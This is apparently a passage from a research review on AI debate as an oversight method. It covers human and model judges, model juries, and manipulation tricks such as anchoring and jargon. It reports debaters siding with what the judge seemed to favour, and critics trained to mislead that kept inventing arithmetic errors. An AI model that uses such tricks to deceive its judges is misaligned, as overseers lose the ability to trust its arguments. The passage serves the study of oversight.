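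Groups did somewhat better. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1%, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also informative, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already reached a favourable conclusion about debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which used disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views, and the researchers gave the model judges matching personas. In the newer study, each person judged only one debate, so one debate could not influence the verdict on the next.

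Neither study trained the debaters to exploit human judges. In their study of cognitive biases, Liu and colleagues tested tricks that such debaters might find. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use anchoring (giving undue weight to whatever comes first), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The 369 participants shifted 8.6 points towards the side using the trick, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

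The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and put none of them off, so the 8.6 points are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The result is more relevant to adversarial training, which also selects whatever works on a model judge. It suggests that some tricks found that way will also work on people, which favours the second reading. Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection, but only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

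Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. But each story used only one speaking order, so the two stories where the accuser spoke first may have been easier than the other two.

### Models as judges and as juries

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so models usually do the judging. Carro and colleagues found that model judges benefited from debate less reliably than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started well above the human participants, so they had less room to improve.

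To imitate people with prior opinions, the researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret, since a model that keeps a belief after hearing good arguments against it may only be following its instructions.

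Juries of seven models were not significantly more accurate than juries of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%, and a judge in the minority was about ten times as likely to switch sides as one in the majority. In juries of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the models differed but lowered it slightly when they were identical, which agrees with the theoretical case for diverse juries. No debater in these experiments had trained against the jury, so the results don't show how long the benefit of mixing models would last if one did.

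### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues (2024) found some support for this assumption in debates about a text the judge could not see. The most persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. That may depend on the setting, since the right answer usually has better passages to quote. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in such experiments weakens when the judge can also read the text.

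Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated what is true from what a debater believes. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions, with a weaker model as the judge. They won more often when they defended their own view, which suggests that arguing against its beliefs puts a debater at some disadvantage. But when another model directly compared arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

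When the models could choose a side, they also tended to defend the position the judge seemed likely to favour, even when they held the opposite view. A debater that believes something false would have the same advantage in defending it, so these findings are stronger evidence that debate favours sincere debaters than that it favours correct ones.

The jury experiments are less encouraging. In panels of three identical models, judges who were alone with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those alone with the wrong answer abandoned it 18% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 19% for the right answer and 26% for the wrong one. The judges in identical panels who were right had also been more confident, so low confidence doesn't explain why they changed their answers.

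The most direct evidence from training comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the usual peak. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer.

Critics did not become honest in the same way. When the judge was weak and the critic was told to mislead it, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The rules of the game help explain the difference, because a critic facing a correct solution can win only if the judge wrongly rejects it. Rewarding the critic for the right verdict would remove that incentive. When the team tried this, using the true answers, the critic became fairly good at recognising wrong solutions but improved only slowly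 at convincing the judge.
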